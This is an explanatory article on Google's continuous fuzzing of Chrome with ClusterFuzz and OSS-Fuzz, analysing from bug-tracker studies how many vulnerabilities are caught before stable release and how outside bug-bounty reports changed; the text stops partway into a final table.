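# Continuous fuzzing at Google and the share of bugs caught before release

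## How continuous fuzzing works and what "caught before release" can mean

Fuzzing finds faults in software by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable errors. It is most useful for programs written in C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer, so one misplaced read or write can make a computer vulnerable to attack. Google's Chrome browser is written mostly in these languages. At the end of 2011, Google's security team brought ClusterFuzz, a system that fuzzes Chrome around the clock, fully online. In 2016 the company launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs ClusterFuzz on open-source projects. By 2019 ClusterFuzz was running on more than 25,000 processor cores, according to *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (Arya, Chang and colleagues, 2019).

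The record of that work bears on how many bugs a company can find in its own software by automatic search before users receive it, and how many remain for outsiders to find. Both numbers depend a good deal on what one counts.

### The fuzzing loop

Early fuzzers threw random data at a program. The ones that OSS-Fuzz runs are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the code each input has executed (its coverage) and use that record to decide what to try next. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, gives the algorithm in thirteen lines. It starts with a pool of seed inputs supplied by the user, such as a few valid image files for an image decoder, and the total coverage of those seeds. It then repeats the following steps until its time runs out.

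1. Pick an input $i$ from the pool.
2. Mutate it into $i'$, for example by flipping a bit or incrementing a number.
3. Run the program on $i'$, recording the coverage and any error.
4. If an error occurred, report it together with $i'$.
5. If no error occurred and $i'$ executed code outside the total so far, add $i'$ to the pool and its coverage to the total.

The last step makes this more efficient than blind guessing. Suppose the decoder rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. A blind fuzzer has about a one-in-4.3-billion chance of getting all four right on each try. When a coverage-guided fuzzer guesses the first byte, it reaches the code that checks the second, so it saves that file and mutates it further. Each remaining byte is then a one-in-256 guess. Even though many mutations are wasted on other parts of the file, the fuzzer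 can find all four bytes in some thousands of tries instead of billions.

Step 4 requires an error that a machine can detect, but many memory faults are silent. A program that reads past the end of a buffer often gets back whatever bytes are there and carries on. Heartbleed, the bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed servers' private keys, was a fault of this kind. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that turns a silent fault into a visible crash. AddressSanitizer catches invalid memory accesses and leaks. MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialised memory, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose result the language does not define, and ThreadSanitizer catches data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination. *ClusterFuzz* (Arya and Chang, 2019), a conference talk by the system's founder and its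 lead developer, estimates that instrumented programs run at about half speed.

A fault that none of these instruments detects goes unreported. If Chrome shows the wrong web address in its address bar, a user may type a password into a fraudulent page, but nothing has crashed, so the fuzzer moves on to the next input. Differential fuzzing is one partial remedy. The fuzzer gives the same input to two implementations of a cipher, for example, and flags any difference in their outputs. This requires a second implementation, and most of a browser's behaviour has none.

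The fuzzer also needs a fuzz target, or harness, which is a small function, sometimes only five lines long, that takes an array of bytes and passes it to one part of the program. Developers write these functions by hand, and code that no target reaches stays unfuzzed however many machines are running. According to *ClusterFuzz*, a Google documentation page for OSS-Fuzz users, ClusterFuzz marks unreached code in red in its coverage reports so that developers can see where a target is missing.

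Chrome also has an older type of fuzzer that ignores coverage and generates whole web pages or scripts, random but valid, to load into the browser. These fuzzers run only a few tests a second, and writing one can take over a thousand lines of code. Arya and Chang still consider them necessary for testing large components and how parts work together, where a five-line target is too narrow.

### One bug's passage through ClusterFuzz

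Finding crashes is easier to scale than sorting them. A cluster that produced thousands of raw crashes a day would soon overwhelm its owners if people had to sort the crashes by hand, and most of ClusterFuzz exists to prevent this. Arya and Chang leave only two jobs in the cycle to people, writing fuzzers and fixing bugs.

In a hypothetical case, a developer changes Chrome's image decoder, and the new code writes past the end of a buffer whenever a file declares a width of zero. Build machines compile the changed source with several sanitizers and upload the result. ClusterFuzz downloads the new build and fuzzes it, drawing on inputs it has saved for that target. *libFuzzer and ClusterFuzz Integration*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, describes this step. Before long, one machine tries a zero-width file, and AddressSanitizer halts the program and prints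 a stack trace, the list of functions running at the moment of the crash.

Fuzzing runs on cheap machines that the cloud provider may switch off at any time. More dependable machines handle the work after fuzzing finds a bug. Google's *Architecture* divides this work into separate tasks for shrinking the input that triggers the bug, finding when the bug was introduced, and checking the fix.

ClusterFuzz has to check whether the crash is new, because one bug can crash the browser many times. It summarizes each crash by its type, whether it looks like a security problem, and a signature taken from the stack trace. Google's *Glossary* calls this signature the "crash state", and it normally consists of the top three informative functions. If the summary exactly matches a known bug, ClusterFuzz treats the crash as a duplicate. A slower second pass counts the single-character edits between signatures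 and groups those that are nearly the same, because one bug can cause crashes in slightly different places.

Then it shrinks the test case by removing parts of the file that aren't needed to reproduce the same crash. This may reduce a file of several hundred kilobytes to the few bytes that cause the crash, in this case the header with its zero width.

To find when a bug was introduced, ClusterFuzz reruns the small file on builds it has kept from earlier days, starting with the middle one. If that build crashes, the bug was already there, so ClusterFuzz searches the earlier builds; if not, it searches the later ones. Each run halves the range, so ten runs are enough to search a thousand builds. According to Arya and Chang, about 40 per cent of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found were regressions, meaning bugs introduced by a change to the software. Many of the others had presumably been in the code since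 before fuzzing began, and bugs that old have usually reached users long before a fuzzer finds them.

ClusterFuzz assigns the bug based on the change that the search found, or sends it to the queue for that part of the product if the search fails, and attaches the shrunken file. It files crashes that it can reproduce, and irreproducible ones only if they keep recurring. It makes no serious attempt to determine whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Arya and Chang say such analysis does not scale, so they assume that all memory corruption is exploitable and roughly rank bugs by the type of crash and whether it occurs inside a sandbox (a process with restricted powers). A count of vulnerabilities found by ClusterFuzz will therefore include some that no attacker could have used.

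The developer submits a fix. ClusterFuzz reruns the crashing file every day on a current build. Once the file no longer causes the crash, ClusterFuzz searches for the change that stopped it and closes the bug. This check exists because developers often believe they have fixed a bug when they have not.

A one-off test campaign could include most of this, but it would miss faults introduced after it ended. If a team fuzzes a browser for a month and then stops, the next thousand changes may add faults that nobody looks for. Arya and colleagues hold that effective fuzzing must be "continuous, done at scale, and integrated into the development process". Continuous fuzzing builds on saved inputs, so each day's search starts from the coverage that earlier days achieved. It also catches a new fault while the change is fresh in its author's mind and easy to undo. Arya and Chang write that "early reverts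 are far easier than CVEs" (a CVE is the public identifier that a disclosed vulnerability may receive).

Arya and colleagues report that ClusterFuzz often detects bugs within hours of their introduction. Ding and Le Goues measured a median of five days on OSS-Fuzz, counting only bugs the fuzzers had found. A bug detected after five days is caught before release only if the code has not yet shipped.

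### Release channels and the bug bounty

Chrome's developers all work on one main copy of the source, which testers can run almost unchanged through the Canary and Dev channels. At a branch point, engineers split off a copy that will become the next numbered version and spend the following weeks stabilising it. Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* describes how that copy goes to the Beta channel, then to a small percentage of ordinary users as an "early stable" release, and then to everyone on the Stable channel. A stable release is the version that ordinary users run, and Canary, Dev and Beta are development releases.

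Chrome moved from a four-week release cycle to a two-week one with version 153, released on 8 September 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *Fresher features, faster fixes*. This shortens the time fuzzers have to find a bug before release. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) lists version 153 as due to branch on 17 August and version 154 on 31 August, with stable releases on 8 and 22 September. On those dates, a change that landed just before the first branch point had 22 days until general release, while one that landed just after it had 36 because it had to wait for version 154. On the old timetable, the intervals would have been 29 and 57 days. Early stable users get the code sooner, nine days after the branch. If the share of bugs caught before release falls after September 2026, the shorter cycle could account for some of the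 fall, even if the fuzzers have not changed.

Google also pays outsiders who find bugs in Chrome, through a bug bounty called the Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), which began in January 2010. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes what happens to an outside report. A member of the security team, with some automated help, reproduces the bug, checks for duplicates, judges its severity and which versions it affects, and passes it to a developer. The developer adds the fix to the main copy and, for serious bugs, also to versions that users already have or will soon receive. A panel then sets the reward. Google assigns a CVE number only when the fix ships in a stable release.

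That last rule makes CVE counts a poor measure of how many security bugs there are. For *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues collected the security reports in Chromium's issue tracker from September 2008 to February 2021. Only 3,166 of the 21,169 valid reports, about 15 per cent, had CVE numbers.

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also offer bounties for bugs that reach the Beta and Dev channels, so outsiders can catch bugs before a stable release. Google can also catch bugs after release.

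### Three measures that come apart

Discussions of fuzzing's success tend to run together three quantities.

The internal share is the fraction of reported vulnerabilities that Google's own staff or tools reported. The pre-release share is the fraction of known vulnerabilities found while they affected only development releases. The volume of external reports is the number of reports per year from everyone else.

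Google finds many Chromium bugs only after they have reached a stable release, so a high share of bugs found internally doesn't imply a high share caught before release. Sivagnanam and colleagues used reporters' e-mail addresses, with corrections for misleading ones, to sort bug reports into external reports, manual internal reports from Google's staff, and automated internal reports from ClusterFuzz and similar tools. Around 90 per cent of the manual internal reports concerned bugs in stable releases. About half of the automated reports concerned the newest development version, but 2,125 concerned bugs that affected a stable release. In its first months, ClusterFuzz detected 95 vulnerabilities, all internal finds by definition, but only 44 were fixed before reaching a stable release, according to the Chromium Blog's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012).

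Neither label is fully reliable. In the data of Sivagnanam and colleagues, 8,449 issues have no release channel recorded, so any pre-release share computed from that data covers only the issues that do. Whether a bug was found inside or outside Google can also depend on the definition, because Google has run a reward programme for fuzzers that feeds bugs found by outsiders' fuzzers into its own pipeline.

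Invented figures for two successive years show how the measures can move.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's finds in development releases | 100 | 200 |
| Google's finds in stable releases | 60 | 120 |
| Outsiders' finds in development releases | 10 | 15 |
| Outsiders' finds in stable releases | 30 | 45 |
| Internal share | 80% | 84% |
| Pre-release share | 55% | 57% |
| External reports | 40 | 60 |

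Both shares improve, but outsiders report 50% more bugs than before, and the number of vulnerabilities discovered only after reaching users rises from 90 to 165. Supporters and critics of the programme could therefore each quote this table accurately.

The number of bugs outsiders report depends on how many people are looking, with what tools, and for what pay, as well as on how many bugs Google has left for them to find. This limits its use as a test of whether fuzzing is using up the supply of bugs, even though it looks like the best one. Google cut Chrome's rewards in May 2026, then in October raised the base reward for memory corruption fourfold, to $2,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Either change could affect the number of reports even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

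### The bugs nobody has found

All three measures count known vulnerabilities. Let $D$ be the number of bugs found in development, $S$ the number found after release, and $U$ the number that are in the code and that nobody has found. Then

$$\text{observed pre-release share} = \frac{D}{D+S}, \qquad \text{true pre-release share} = \frac{D}{D+S+U}.$$

Since $U$ cannot be negative, the observed share is an upper bound on the true share, and the two are equal only if no unknown bugs remain. With 60 bugs found in development and 40 after release, the observed share is 60 per cent. If another 100 remain undiscovered, the true share is 30 per cent. A low observed share therefore means that the true share is also low, but a high one may mean either that the fuzzers caught nearly every bug or that nobody has looked hard enough for the ones they missed.

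The bound holds for a fixed set of bugs followed over time, but published figures usually go by calendar year. The bugs found after release in a given year include some from code written long before. A new fuzz target that finds ten-year-old bugs adds to $S$ and lowers that year's share, even though those finds don't measure how well the fuzzers catch bugs in new code. For the newest code, the share is too high, because the bugs that will be found long after release have not been counted yet.

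Can one estimate $U$? Ecologists have a standard trick for counting the fish in a lake: catch some, mark them, put them back, catch a second batch and see how many have marks. Applied to bugs, the two catches are what insiders and outsiders find. Suppose Google finds 100 bugs, outsiders find 50, and 5 bugs are on both lists. If the outsiders' 50 are a fair sample of all the bugs in the program, then Google has found about 5 in 50 of the total, or 10 per cent. Its 100 bugs are therefore a tenth of the whole:

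$$N \approx \frac{100 \times 50}{5} = 1{,}000.$$

The two lists contain 145 different bugs, which leaves 855 unknown. If 87 of the 145 were found during development, the observed pre-release share is 60 per cent and the true share is under 9 per cent. The estimated total of 1,000 bugs also depends heavily on how many bugs appear on both lists. One more shared bug would lower it to 833, and one fewer would raise it to 1,250.

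The assumptions behind this estimate fail for Chrome. One is that the fish are put back after the first catch, but Google fixes the bugs it finds, so outsiders who arrive after a fix cannot find the same bug again. Suppose that 80 of Google's 100 bugs were fixed before the outsiders began, leaving 20 that they could still find. If 5 of the outsiders' 50 bugs were among those 20, the remaining pool held about 200 bugs and the original total was about 280, compared with the 1,000 estimated earlier from the same three counts. Sivagnanam and colleagues do find rediscovery in the tracker, with 3,343 duplicate reports against 17,826 originals, but a quick fix leaves less time for a second person to find the bug.

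The two groups also tend to find different kinds of bugs. If a program has 110 memory faults and 50 flaws in its user interface, Google's fuzzers might find 100 of the memory faults, while outsiders find 45 of the interface flaws and 5 memory faults that Google already has. The counts are again 100, 50 and 5, so the formula again gives 1,000, although the program has 160 bugs and only 15 remain unfound. Chrome resembles this case to some degree. Among reports on stable releases, Sivagnanam and colleagues found that errors at the bounds of a memory buffer made up 43 per cent of manual internal reports, 30 per cent of automated ones and 22 per cent of external ones, and that outsiders reported more bugs in the user interface. Using statistical tests, they rejected the hypothesis that external and manual internal reports follow the same distribution, whether by severity, type of weakness, component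 or programming language.

Both of these failures make the estimate too high, but it can also be too low. The popular fuzzing engines are free, and since 2019 anyone has been able to run ClusterFuzz itself. To the extent that outsiders run the same tools on the same code, both groups find the same easy bugs, which increases the overlap. The estimate is then too low because the bugs those tools cannot reach appear in neither list.

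## ClusterFuzz in Chrome: how many vulnerabilities were found before the stable release

ClusterFuzz detected 95 vulnerabilities in its first months, and developers fixed 44 of them (46 per cent) before the faulty code reached a stable release, according to a Chromium Blog post of 26 April 2012. At the time, several hundred virtual machines ran about 6,000 copies of Chrome at once and tried around 50 million test cases a day. Capacity had quadrupled since the system began, and Google planned to quadruple it again within weeks. The team expected security regressions in stable releases to become "increasingly less common".

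The 46 per cent covers only bugs that ClusterFuzz found, not those it missed and outsiders reported, so the share for Chrome as a whole was probably lower. The figure may also understate how well ClusterFuzz caught new bugs, because a new fuzzer also finds old bugs that have already reached users. The blog post doesn't give the bugs' ages, but if 40 of the 51 late finds were older than ClusterFuzz, the system caught 44 of the 55 newer bugs in time, or 80 per cent. If only 10 were older, it caught 44 of 85, or 52 per cent.

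### What the later totals count

Most of Google's later figures are running totals that aren't broken down by release channel, and some cover only vulnerabilities while others cover all bugs. The table below combines figures from the 2012 post, Computerworld's *Google open sources ClusterFuzz*, Chromium's undated *Security Bugs* page, and Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), a series of reports by the Chrome security team that begins in 2013.

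| Date | Scale | Finds | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 6,000 Chrome instances, 50 million tests a day | 95 since late 2011 | Vulnerabilities |
| First quarter of 2013 | | 132 in the quarter | Security bugs |
| 1 July 2013 | | 822 to date | Bugs found and fixed, type not given |
| Third quarter of 2014 | | 155 and 275 since the previous update | Security bugs and functional bugs |
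| Second quarter of 2015 | About 8,000 cores | | |
| Second quarter of 2016 | 115 fuzz targets, about 500 billion tests a day | | |
| Undated | Over 12,000 cores, hundreds of millions of tests a day | About 2,000 since 2009 | Security bugs in Chromium and third-party software |
| February 2019 | 25,000 cores | About 16,000 to date | All bugs in Chrome |
| First quarter of 2019 | | Over 30,000 to date | All bugs in Chrome and more than 200 open-source projects |

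The number of tests a day rose ten-thousandfold in four years, mostly because what counted as a test changed. In late 2015 the team connected ClusterFuzz to libFuzzer, a coverage-guided engine that calls a single function repeatedly without loading the browser. If the cluster still had about 8,000 cores in mid-2016, each was running about 700 tests a second. Security reports from inside Google rose only about 6 per cent between 2012 and 2016, so the number of tests is a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a fuzzer finds.

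The totals for all bugs are also misleading because most of those bugs were not vulnerabilities. Security bugs made up 36 per cent of the bugs found in the third quarter of 2014. In Sivagnanam and colleagues' data, automated tools had filed 7,505 valid security reports by February 2021, less than half of the 16,000 Chrome bugs that Google had announced two years earlier.

Finds also came in bursts when the team fuzzed something new. In the last quarter of 2018, Chromium reported 93 new bugs from bringing libFuzzer to Windows, 100 from new 32-bit Linux configurations, and 157 from a month in which developers competed to write fuzz targets. Many of these bugs were probably in old code that nobody had fuzzed in that way before. When the number of bugs found internally rose from 380 in 2013 to 653 in 2014, the Chrome team warned that vulnerability counting is not "a good standalone metric for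 security" and wrote that more bugs found meant more bugs fixed.

### Two studies of the bug tracker

Calculating the share of vulnerabilities found before the stable release requires individual reports, each with a date and a release channel. One research group has twice collected such reports from Chromium's public issue tracker.

For their 2021 study, Sivagnanam and colleagues downloaded all 766,529 issues filed between September 2008 and February 2021, most of which were ordinary bugs. They kept issues that had a security label or the type "Bug-Security", along with duplicates of those issues. This left 21,422 issues, about 250 of which they set aside as invalid. The tracker covers both the browser and the operating system Chromium OS, so the results are not only about Chrome.

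The researchers counted reporters with Google and Chromium e-mail addresses as internal and everyone else as external, but they had to correct some cases. One frequent reporter used a Gmail address but evidently worked on the security team, because they announced rewards to outsiders in the comments. Another had left the team and was collecting rewards as an outsider under an old Chromium address. A larger problem was that outsiders sometimes report bugs to Google privately, and Google then files them in the tracker, mostly through ClusterFuzz, so fuzzing would have been credited with bugs that outsiders found. To identify these bugs, the researchers checked Chrome's release notes and searched the comments for phrases such as "originally reported by" or "congratulations" followed by the name of someone copied on the issue.

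Internal reports filed under ClusterFuzz's address or a Google service account counted as automated (7,505), and all other internal reports counted as manual (4,127). There were 9,537 external reports.

The address on a report shows who filed it, though, and that person may not have found the bug. Chromium switched on automatic filing only in the third quarter of 2016, to remove the human delay in reporting regressions. If staff filed ClusterFuzz's finds under their own addresses before then, the manual group includes bugs that ClusterFuzz found. This might partly explain why errors at the bounds of a memory buffer, which fuzzers are good at finding, are so common in that group.

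Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) extended the data to 13 September 2022 in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, and added Mozilla's Firefox browser for comparison. They had 25,358 valid Chromium reports, 13,137 internal and 12,221 external, and did not separate internal reports made by people from those made by machines. They assigned release channels using the tracker labels that record which versions a security bug affects. They merged Beta and the newest development code ("head") into one development category, and excluded reports that affected both stable and development releases. That left 8,152 reports on stable releases and 5,325 on development releases, a pre-release share of 40 per cent over the whole period.

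### The pre-release share by year

The yearly shares are calculated from the counts Atefi and colleagues give for each year. The last column is the fraction of each year's reports with a usable channel label.

| Year | Stable reports | Development reports | Pre-release share | Reports with a usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 716 | 103 | 13% | 51% |
| 2013 | 551 | 96 | 15% | 44% |
| 2014 | 776 | 338 | 30% | 62% |
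| 2015 | 651 | 401 | 38% | 67% |
| 2016 | 637 | 538 | 46% | 60% |
| 2017 | 941 | 665 | 41% | 61% |
| 2018 | 875 | 794 | 48% | 61% |
| 2019 | 860 | 1,066 | 55% | 61% |
| 2020 | 685 | 512 | 43% | 50% |
| 2021 | 435 | 624 | 59% | 38% |
| 2022 (to 13 September) | 44 | 160 | 78% | 22% |

The data from before 2012 are of little use. There are 27 development reports for 2011 and none for 2010, against 361 on stable releases. Chrome was changing every day, so the absence of development bugs in 2010 probably reflects how people labelled reports at the time.

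From 2012 to 2019, the share of bugs found before the stable release roughly quadrupled because people and machines reported ten times as many bugs in development code. Reports of bugs in stable releases also rose, from 716 to 860, with a peak of 941 in 2017.

This matters for the expectation Google voiced in 2012. If fuzzers were catching bugs that would otherwise have been reported after release, reports should have moved from the stable column to the development column, but the stable column did not shrink through 2019. Many of the additional finds may have been bugs that nobody would otherwise have reported, at least not within these years. Developers may also have been adding more faulty code each year, in which case a fairly flat stable count could be a considerable success. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many vulnerabilities developers introduced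 each year, which the tracker doesn't record.

In 2020 the share dropped to 43 per cent, as development reports fell by half and stable reports by a fifth. Chromium retired about 50 duplicate or unneeded fuzzers that spring and was rewriting several others, but the data don't link the fall to those changes. The fuzzers may have found less because they were working less well or because there was less to find, and either would lower the share.

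Firefox's pre-release share, calculated the same way, fell from 57 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2019 and 40 per cent in 2021, so Chrome's rise in those years was not shared by every browser. The comparison is loose because Atefi and colleagues defined Firefox's stable bugs differently, as those that appear in Mozilla's security advisories.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Nearly half of the Chromium reports, 11,881 of 25,358, have no usable channel label, so the estimated pre-release shares could be far off. For 2012, which has 789 such reports, the share would be 6 per cent if all of them concerned stable releases and 55 per cent if all concerned development releases. For 2019, which has 1,223, the same assumptions give 34 and 73 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the labelled reports cannot strictly prove that the share rose.

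However, the missing reports could cancel this rise only if they followed an odd pattern. Among the labelled reports, the share about development code rose from 13 per cent in 2012 to 55 per cent in 2019. If the true share were 45 per cent in both years, for example, the share among the missing reports would have had to fall from 79 to 29 per cent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the true share rose up to 2019, though its exact level is uncertain.

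The evidence for the latest years is weaker. For 2021 the same bounds run from 22 to 84 per cent, and the 2022 share is based on 204 labelled reports out of 937. Chromium also hides some security bugs from the public. If it hides them until users have the fix, the researchers' last download would have missed more stable bugs than development bugs, because stable bugs take longer to fix. That would help explain why 2022 has only 44 stable reports.

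Outsiders' reports are also more likely to lack a usable label. Atefi and colleagues' percentages for each group imply that about 66 per cent of internal reports have one, against about 40 per cent of external reports. Because outsiders mostly report bugs in stable releases, the labelled sample overstates the share of bugs found before release. If the unlabelled reports in each group resemble the labelled ones, the share for the whole period drops from 40 to 36 per cent. The correction could be larger for 2021, when outsiders filed most of the reports.

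Excluding reports that affect both stable and pre-release versions also raises the share of bugs caught before release. These bugs have reached ordinary users, so they should be counted with the stable bugs. Atefi and colleagues do not say how many such reports they excluded. If there were 100 in 2021, counting them would lower that year's share from 59 to 54 per cent.

Some of the reports may also not describe vulnerabilities. Chromium's staff close an issue as "WontFix" when they cannot reproduce it, the program is working as intended, or the issue is obsolete. Sivagnanam and colleagues kept all 6,130 issues with this status, more than a quarter of their dataset, because ten of them had earned rewards. Atefi and colleagues likewise counted any report not marked invalid, which is probably one reason why they have 1,023 internal reports for 2014, when Google counted 653 bugs.

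The effect on the trend depends on which of these reports have channel labels. A labelled report of an irreproducible crash in a development build, filed by ClusterFuzz, would inflate the share, while a labelled but mistaken complaint about a stable release would lower it. If staff never labelled the issues they closed this way, the share is unaffected, and the labels would cover about 85 per cent of the remaining reports in the 2021 dataset, compared with 60 per cent of all reports.

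The yearly share can also change because of a new tool rather than a change in the software. On one day in July 2014, ClusterFuzz identified 113 vulnerabilities with the newly introduced MemorySanitizer. Sivagnanam and colleagues left them out of parts of their timing analysis because all 113 had the same report date and nearly the same fix time. They still appear in the yearly counts, and neither study gives their release channel. Removing them would lower the 2014 share from 30 to 22 per cent if all had development labels, or raise it to 34 per cent if all had stable labels. The share for 2013 was 15 per cent, so this batch could account for about half of the jump in 2014, but not for the later increases.

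### Release channel by type of reporter

Fuzzing is the most plausible cause of the rise, because ClusterFuzz, unlike the other sources of reports, mainly tests new code. In Sivagnanam and colleagues' data, about half of the automated internal reports concerned head (the latest development code), compared with 12 per cent of external reports. Stable releases accounted for 81 per cent of external reports and about 90 per cent of reports from Google's staff.

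Counting reports from both people and machines, Atefi and colleagues put the stable share at 50 per cent for internal reports and 79 per cent for external ones, which leaves pre-release shares of 50 and 21 per cent. If those shares had been the same every year, changes in the mix of internal and external reports could have moved the overall pre-release share only between 21 and 50 per cent. It went from 13 to 55 per cent, so the share must have changed within at least one of the groups. The change most likely happened inside Google, where machines could take over work that people had done, although neither study publishes the yearly split between people and machines.

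Chromium reported that in 2014 more than half of the bugs in its reward programme "were found and fixed before they hit the stable channel". This seems to conflict with the tracker data, in which only about a fifth of outsiders' reports concern development releases. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of bugs, since many outside reports earn no reward. The reward programme also included fuzzers that outsiders had written and Google ran on ClusterFuzz. Five of these fuzzers found 33 security vulnerabilities around the end of 2014, through the same continuous testing of new code that found ClusterFuzz's other bugs.

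Atefi and colleagues counted only 198 outsiders who reported bugs in development releases, compared with 1,297 who reported bugs in stable releases. They suggest that bounty programmes should encourage outsiders to examine development releases more.

They also used these numbers to argue that testing during development removes the easy bugs. They measured difficulty by rediscovery, a second, independent report of the same vulnerability. In Chromium, stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters as development versions, and each stable bug stayed unfixed about 6.5 times as long, which together gave outsiders roughly 43 times the opportunity to rediscover it. Yet the rediscovery rate only doubled, with 4.3 per cent of development vulnerabilities and 8.6 per cent of stable ones rediscovered at least once.

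The multiplication is crude because reporters don't all put in equal effort and Google's own staff and tools can also rediscover bugs. The data also include some counterevidence. Second reports of stable bugs cluster in the first few days after the first report, and Atefi and colleagues infer that some fairly easy bugs go unnoticed during development.

Attackers have little reason to use a bug that exists only in test versions. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks, all of which affected stable releases. The 2021 study, which relied on keyword searches, found that 71 per cent of a looser list of 170 exploited vulnerabilities affected stable releases.

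### From new bug to fix

On average, developers fixed vulnerabilities in development releases 12 days after the first report, and those in stable releases after 81 days. Early discovery may explain part of this difference, because the change that caused a new bug is easier to identify and undo.

However, the two groups contain different kinds of bugs. Expired pointers, where a program uses memory it has already released, took an average of 30 days to fix, buffer errors took 50, and permission problems took 103. Fuzzers are good at finding the first two and supply a small file that triggers the crash, while outsiders report more of the slow-to-fix bugs in the user interface. In Firefox the order was reversed, with development bugs averaging 103 days and stable ones 74, so the gap is not inevitable.

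The times behind these averages also vary widely. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that developers fixed half of all issues within 8 days, but half of the fixes took up to 55 days to reach a release. Delay between a fix and its release is especially risky for stable bugs, because Chromium's source code is public and an attacker can work out the vulnerability from the fix before users have the update. Ordinary users are not exposed to this risk if a bug is fixed before its code ships. Chromium reported that the median delay between a published fix and its release fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, after it began issuing security updates every two weeks.

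All of these times begin with the first report, but whether a bug is caught before release also depends on how long it goes unnoticed before that. Arya and colleagues stressed that ClusterFuzz often finds bugs within hours. Abreu, Ivančić and colleagues, another group that included Google engineers, wrote in *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* that a bug is often reported "days, months, and in extreme cases even years" after a developer introduces it. Their paper covers fuzzing of Google's internal code and of open-source libraries, not Chrome in particular. As of September 2020, that operation was running several thousand fuzz targets on 30,000 virtual machines, so a shortage of computers is unlikely to fully explain the delays.

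Both accounts can be right. If a developer breaks code that an existing target already reaches, and a saved input exercises the broken code, the next build may crash almost at once. If the fault appears only with a rare combination of values, the fuzzer has to find that combination by chance, and Abreu and colleagues point out that random search cannot guarantee finding regressions quickly. A new or extended target can also reveal a fault that has existed for years in code that no target reached before.

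Late reports are also harder to deal with, because by then thousands of other changes have gone into the code. Abreu and colleagues automated the search for the change that caused each crash and added the result to the bug report. Developers could already run this search themselves, but once the system did it for them, they fixed bugs in Google's proprietary code 2.23 times faster on average. Some of that improvement may come from selection, because the tool reported only changes made in the six months before the bug report, and bugs with a recent, identifiable cause are probably easier to fix.

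In 2019 Chrome was on a six-week development cycle, so a regression that took a fuzzer months to find would usually have reached a stable release by then. Faster machines could shorten some of those delays, but only in code that the fuzzers reached. At the end of 2019, Chromium put fuzzing coverage of Chrome at 48 per cent, just short of its goal of 50.

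## Who reported Chrome's vulnerabilities, and whether outside reports fell

Outsiders filed 45 per cent of the valid security reports in Chromium's tracker between September 2008 and February 2021, more than either Google's staff or its automated tools. The table uses counts from Sivagnanam and colleagues. The third column leaves out reports with no severity rating.

| Reporter | All valid reports | Reports with a severity rating | Reports affecting stable releases |
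|---|---|---|---|
| Google's automated tools | 7,505 (35%) | 6,582 (45%) | 2,125 (27%) |
| Google's staff | 4,127 (19%) | 3,244 (22%) | 2,224 (28%) |
| Outsiders | 9,537 (45%) | 4,840 (33%) | 3,462 (44%) |

Almost half of outsiders' reports have no severity rating, compared with 21 per cent of those from Google's staff and 12 per cent of those from its tools. Among outsiders' reports on stable releases, the versions ordinary users run, only 3 per cent lack a rating. Most of the unrated reports must therefore also lack a release channel, which suggests that staff closed many of them without confirming a vulnerability. Outsiders' share of the real vulnerabilities was probably closer to a third than to 45 per cent, but they were still the largest source of reports on stable releases.

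### Reports by year

External reports rose as ClusterFuzz grew, though they should have fallen if fuzzing was leaving outsiders less to find. The table gives yearly counts for Chromium and Firefox from Atefi and colleagues, and the external share calculated from those counts.

| Year | Chromium internal | Chromium external | Chromium external share | Firefox internal | Firefox external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
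| 2009 | 146 | 83 | 36% | | |
| 2010 | 455 | 436 | 49% | | |
| 2011 | 632 | 590 | 48% | | |
| 2012 | 867 | 741 | 46% | 502 | 196 |
| 2013 | 833 | 638 | 43% | 549 | 213 |
| 2014 | 1,023 | 761 | 43% | 510 | 173 |
| 2015 | 762 | 801 | 51% | 460 | 236 |
| 2016 | 915 | 1,037 | 53% | 461 | 246 |
| 2017 | 1,590 | 1,024 | 39% | 555 | 282 |
| 2018 | 1,551 | 1,164 | 43% | 329 | 169 |
| 2019 | 1,908 | 1,241 | 39% | 311 | 131 |
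| 2020 | 1,039 | 1,338 | 56% | 275 | 84 |
| 2021 | 1,130 | 1,665 | 60% | 206 | 88 |
| 2022 (partial) | 263 | 674 | 72% | 57 | 17 |

Between 2012 and 2019, external reports of Chromium vulnerabilities rose by two-thirds, but their share of all reports fell from 46 to 39 per cent because internal reports more than doubled. The external share then rose to 60 per cent in 2021, mostly because internal reports had dropped. If Google had filed as many reports in 2021 as in 2019, the external share would have been 47 per cent.

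Duplicate reports don't explain the rise. The tracker has 373 duplicates from 2021. Even if outsiders filed all of them, they still filed at least 1,292 original reports that year, compared with at most 741 in 2012.

The 2022 figures stop on 13 September, and recent reports were probably still hidden. According to Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*, a guide for staff who label bugs, security reports become public 14 weeks after they close. If that rule applied in 2022, the data would include few reports closed after 7 June. The 72 per cent external share is also unreliable, because reports that staff rejected quickly would have become public sooner than reports of bugs that took months to fix.

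### Rewarded reports from 2021 to 2025

The public figures for later years come from Google's bounty programme, which covers a much smaller set of reports. The figures below for 2021, 2022 and 2024 come from Google's annual reviews (Google, 2022, 2023, 2025). Those for 2023 come from the technology news site 9to5Google, and those for 2025 from the trade publication SecurityWeek.

| Year | Reports | Scope | Payments |
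|---|---|---|---|
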